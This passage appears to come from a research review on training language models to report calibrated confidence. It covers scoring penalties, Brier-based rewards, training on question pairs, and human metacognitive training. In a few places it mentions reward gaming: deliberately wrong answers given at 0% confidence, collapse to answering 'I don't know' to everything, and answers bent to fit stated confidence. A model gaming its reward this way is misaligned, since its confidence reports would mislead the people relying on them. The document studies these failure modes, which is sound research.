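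A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × penalty

The table shows the expected score for answering, compared with zero for "I don't know".

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

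To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be t / (1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 3 for a threshold of 75%. Kalai and colleagues give this formula but list the penalty for 75% as 2, which is inconsistent with it. They propose stating the threshold in the instructions of existing benchmarks, as some school exams do.

The incentive also affects how models rank. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. If one guesses on those 40 and the other abstains, the guesser has an expected score of 68 and the other scores 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser's expected score falls to 36, below the other model's 60.

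This explains why a model would guess, but not why it would sound certain. Right-or-wrong grading ignores stated confidence, so a model could guess and add "I'm only 20% sure" without losing points. Overconfidence needs another cause, such as raters' preferences or habits learned from text. Kalai and colleagues also don't test their argument by training the same model under both grading schemes. A stated threshold works only if the model follows it, and GPT-4o followed thresholds poorly in the abstention experiments.

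### Proper scoring rules as rewards

A developer who wants accurate confidence can reward it. A scoring rule is proper if the answerer gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score has this property. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected score (lower is better) is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's choice of q doesn't affect the last term, and the squared difference is zero only when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while 95% gives about 0.27 and 50% gives 0.25. Some other rules that look reasonable encourage exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, the average penalty for this answer would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

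Used alone, the Brier score would allow a trick. A model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for correctness:

reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus (q − outcome)²

If a model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it can favor deliberate mistakes. With honest confidence, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberate mistake at 0% confidence would earn zero.

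Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model reasoned, answered and then stated its confidence. The table compares this model with the untrained model and with one rewarded only for correctness. The last two columns are averages over six question sets that the models had not trained on.

| Confidence signal | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
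|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probability, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Stated, correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, the model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.37 at 63% accuracy, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. But its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, so they contained information about its mistakes that its stated confidence did not reflect.

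On HotpotQA, the Brier reward raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.69, still slightly below that of the other model's token probabilities. The training may therefore have only taught the model to report information that such a model's token probabilities already contain. On the other question sets, stated confidence did better than the token probabilities, so better reporting of that information cannot fully explain the improvement.

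Some of the gain on HotpotQA may also have come from questions that were visibly hard. Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, and any careful reader could notice that information was missing and lower their confidence. A separate classifier, trained to judge the answers of the correctness-only model, reached an AUROC of 0.66, close to the 0.69.

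Later methods vary the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from a correctness reward, but it uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the answer. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a Brier reward with one based on a calibrated measure of entropy.

### Training on single questions and on pairs

A model's confidence estimates can improve after training for several reasons. The model may have gained access to information it already held, it may have learned which kinds of question it usually gets wrong, or it may just state lower numbers. Lower numbers alone can reduce calibration error but can't improve the AUROC. Researchers can help separate the first two explanations by training a second model on the same record of right and wrong answers, as in the tests of privileged access.

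Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question and gave its confidence as a number. In the other, it was given two questions, chose the one it was more likely to get right, and then answered both.

The training targets came from the model's own repeated answers. For each question, the researchers measured how often the model gave its most common answer. They converted this agreement into a confidence figure based on how accurate the answers were at each level of agreement. For pairs of questions, the target was the one with higher agreement.

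Before training, GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence was mostly 85%, 90% or 95%. Training on single school mathematics problems raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.53 to 0.76 on new problems of the same kind and cut its calibration error from 0.75 to 0.04. Accuracy hardly changed, so better answers do not explain the gain. The next table shows the AUROC in subjects the model was not trained on.

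| Test | Before | Trained on single questions | Trained on pairs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Single-question training raised the AUROC, so it did more than shift the level of confidence. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC improved even though the calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.18. Training on pairs did not help the model rate single questions. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines rather than improving one underlying estimate of uncertainty.

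The evidence is mixed on whether single-question training helps a model choose between two questions. After this training, the model was no better at choosing the question with the higher agreement. But when it answered one medical question correctly and the other incorrectly, the share of cases in which it chose the correctly answered one rose significantly, from 66% to 74%. The tasks also differ in timing, since the model chose between the two questions before answering either and so could not use anything it might learn from producing the answers.

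Training on both tasks gave the best AUROCs for single questions, including for Llama. It did not help Llama with pairs, where agreement-based scores averaged 0.66 after joint training and 0.69 after training on pairs alone. Because the training transferred to medicine and law, the models probably learned more than which topics to distrust. They could still have learned general signs of a hard question. Measuring how much of the gain depended on self-knowledge would require a comparison with another model trained on the same targets.

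### Training models to know what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to rule out such alternatives. For each trivia question, they asked the model for the answer in one conversation and "Do you know the answer to the following question?" in another. The model earned two points for a right answer and a "yes", one point for a "no" regardless of its answer, and none for a wrong answer and a "yes". When they rewarded only the match between the two replies, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything.

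Their method tests many copies of a model, each with randomly changed weights, and moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. They measured the result with type 2 d′, which here is the separation between the model's rate of "yes" for questions it got right and its rate for questions it got wrong.

| Model | Type 2 d′ before | Type 2 d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
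|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

Accuracy rose in four of the five models, which makes their gains harder to interpret. It fell slightly in Qwen2.5 1.5B, so higher accuracy cannot explain that model's improvement. Type 2 d′ assumes bell curves of equal width, an assumption Galvin and colleagues criticised, so it is more prone to bias than Park and colleagues suggest. But the AUROC, calculated from the probability of "yes", also rose in the three Qwen models, from between 0.60 and 0.68 to about 0.75.

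For the smallest Qwen model, the AUROC before training was 0.67. Assuming two bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.63, far above the 0.20 measured from its yes-or-no replies. Much of its improvement may therefore have come from replying in line with information already in its token probabilities. In the 3B and 7B models, the replies and probabilities agreed more closely before training, so their gains look more like an increase in information.

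By comparison, ordinary calibration training in Qwen2.5 3B mostly changed the overall level of confidence. It cut the calibration error from 0.73 to 0.02 but raised the AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64. The model's confidence was still poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, which the calibration error alone doesn't show.

To test whether the model relied on familiar topics, Park and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of a set of questions and answers about invented events. It then got about 52% right. After confidence training on real trivia, its type 2 d′ for the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. An outsider could not use general knowledge to predict which of these questions the model would get right. But if the test included both halves, as the accuracy suggests, the model could predict this by recognising the questions it had trained on. That would be private information,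 though closer to a feeling of familiarity than to checking whether it could retrieve the answer.

The gains also carried over to other trivia sets and, less strongly, to school science questions, where type 2 d′ after training was between 0.22 and 0.53. Since the model judges whether it knows the answer without seeing its reply, these tests do not show whether it can detect a mistake it has just made.

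### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models for faithful calibration, which means expressing confidence that matches how often a model's own repeated answers agree. The reward also included terms for correctness and ordinary calibration.

The model attached a confidence figure to each sentence it wrote. It then estimated what share of those figures were faithful, meaning close to the measured agreement. The accuracy of this self-assessment is:

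Z = 1 − (estimated share − actual share)²

When a reply was more faithful than the average of several replies to the same question, training increased the weight of the faithfulness part of the learning signal by multiplying it by 1 + Z. The models were trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten datasets. The table shows their average faithfulness on a revised version of the cMFG score, where 1 is perfect.

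| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Liu and colleagues report an advantage of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, with the largest advantage on Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning slightly reduced that model's faithfulness. For Llama, the advantage was 9%.

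It is also unclear how much the self-assessment contributed. A model that estimates 90% when the actual share is 60% still has a Z of 0.91, so its multiplier is 1.91 instead of 2. For most replies, the method may do little more than double the weight of above-average faithfulness. The main comparison removes the multiplier, so it cannot separate the effect of the self-assessment from the effect of this doubling. A comparison that gave every above-average reply a fixed multiplier of 2 would separate them.

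On factual questions, the models' stated confidence followed the agreement among their answers at low, middle and high levels, so a general shift towards hedging probably does not explain the result. Training seems either to have improved the models' access to how variable their answers are or to have taught them which questions make their answers vary. Asking another model to predict the same agreement would help to decide between these explanations. Researchers should also check that training did not change the agreement itself, since a model can become more faithful by making its answers fit its stated confidence.

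More faithful confidence did not always predict mistakes better. Liu and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, where lower is better, for how well the models' internal confidence matched accuracy. Llama scored 0.26 with metacognitive feedback and 0.20 with ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen did better with metacognitive feedback, scoring 0.19 compared with 0.26.

### Training people's confidence

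People can receive similar feedback. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, participants practised a perceptual task over eight sessions. One group of 29 received feedback on their confidence judgements, while a control group of 32 received feedback only on their decisions. The first group's Brier scores improved relative to the control group's, both on new stimuli and on a memory task they had not practised.

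A change in the level of confidence alone could have improved the Brier score, so the study also calculated M-ratios. Both the level and the M-ratio had changed, and early shifts in level predicted later gains in M-ratio. This analysis is more informative than those in the three studies of language models, because the M-ratio accounts for task performance. The transfer to memory also fits the correlations between tasks that Mazancieux and colleagues found, although they concluded that people draw on both general and task-specific resources.

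The result is disputed. Rouy and colleagues argued in 2022 that the original experiment paid no rewards in its first session and that its instructions for the confidence scale did not match its reward scheme. They corrected both problems, repeated the training, and found moderate evidence that it did not improve metacognition. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from participants learning how the experimenters wanted them to use the scale, much as a language model can learn to write lower confidence ratings.

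Correcting how confident people are may not change how they act. In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, participants predicted their performance on a memory task and received feedback on their predictions. The training removed the underconfidence seen in the control group, but both groups still set more reminders than they needed.
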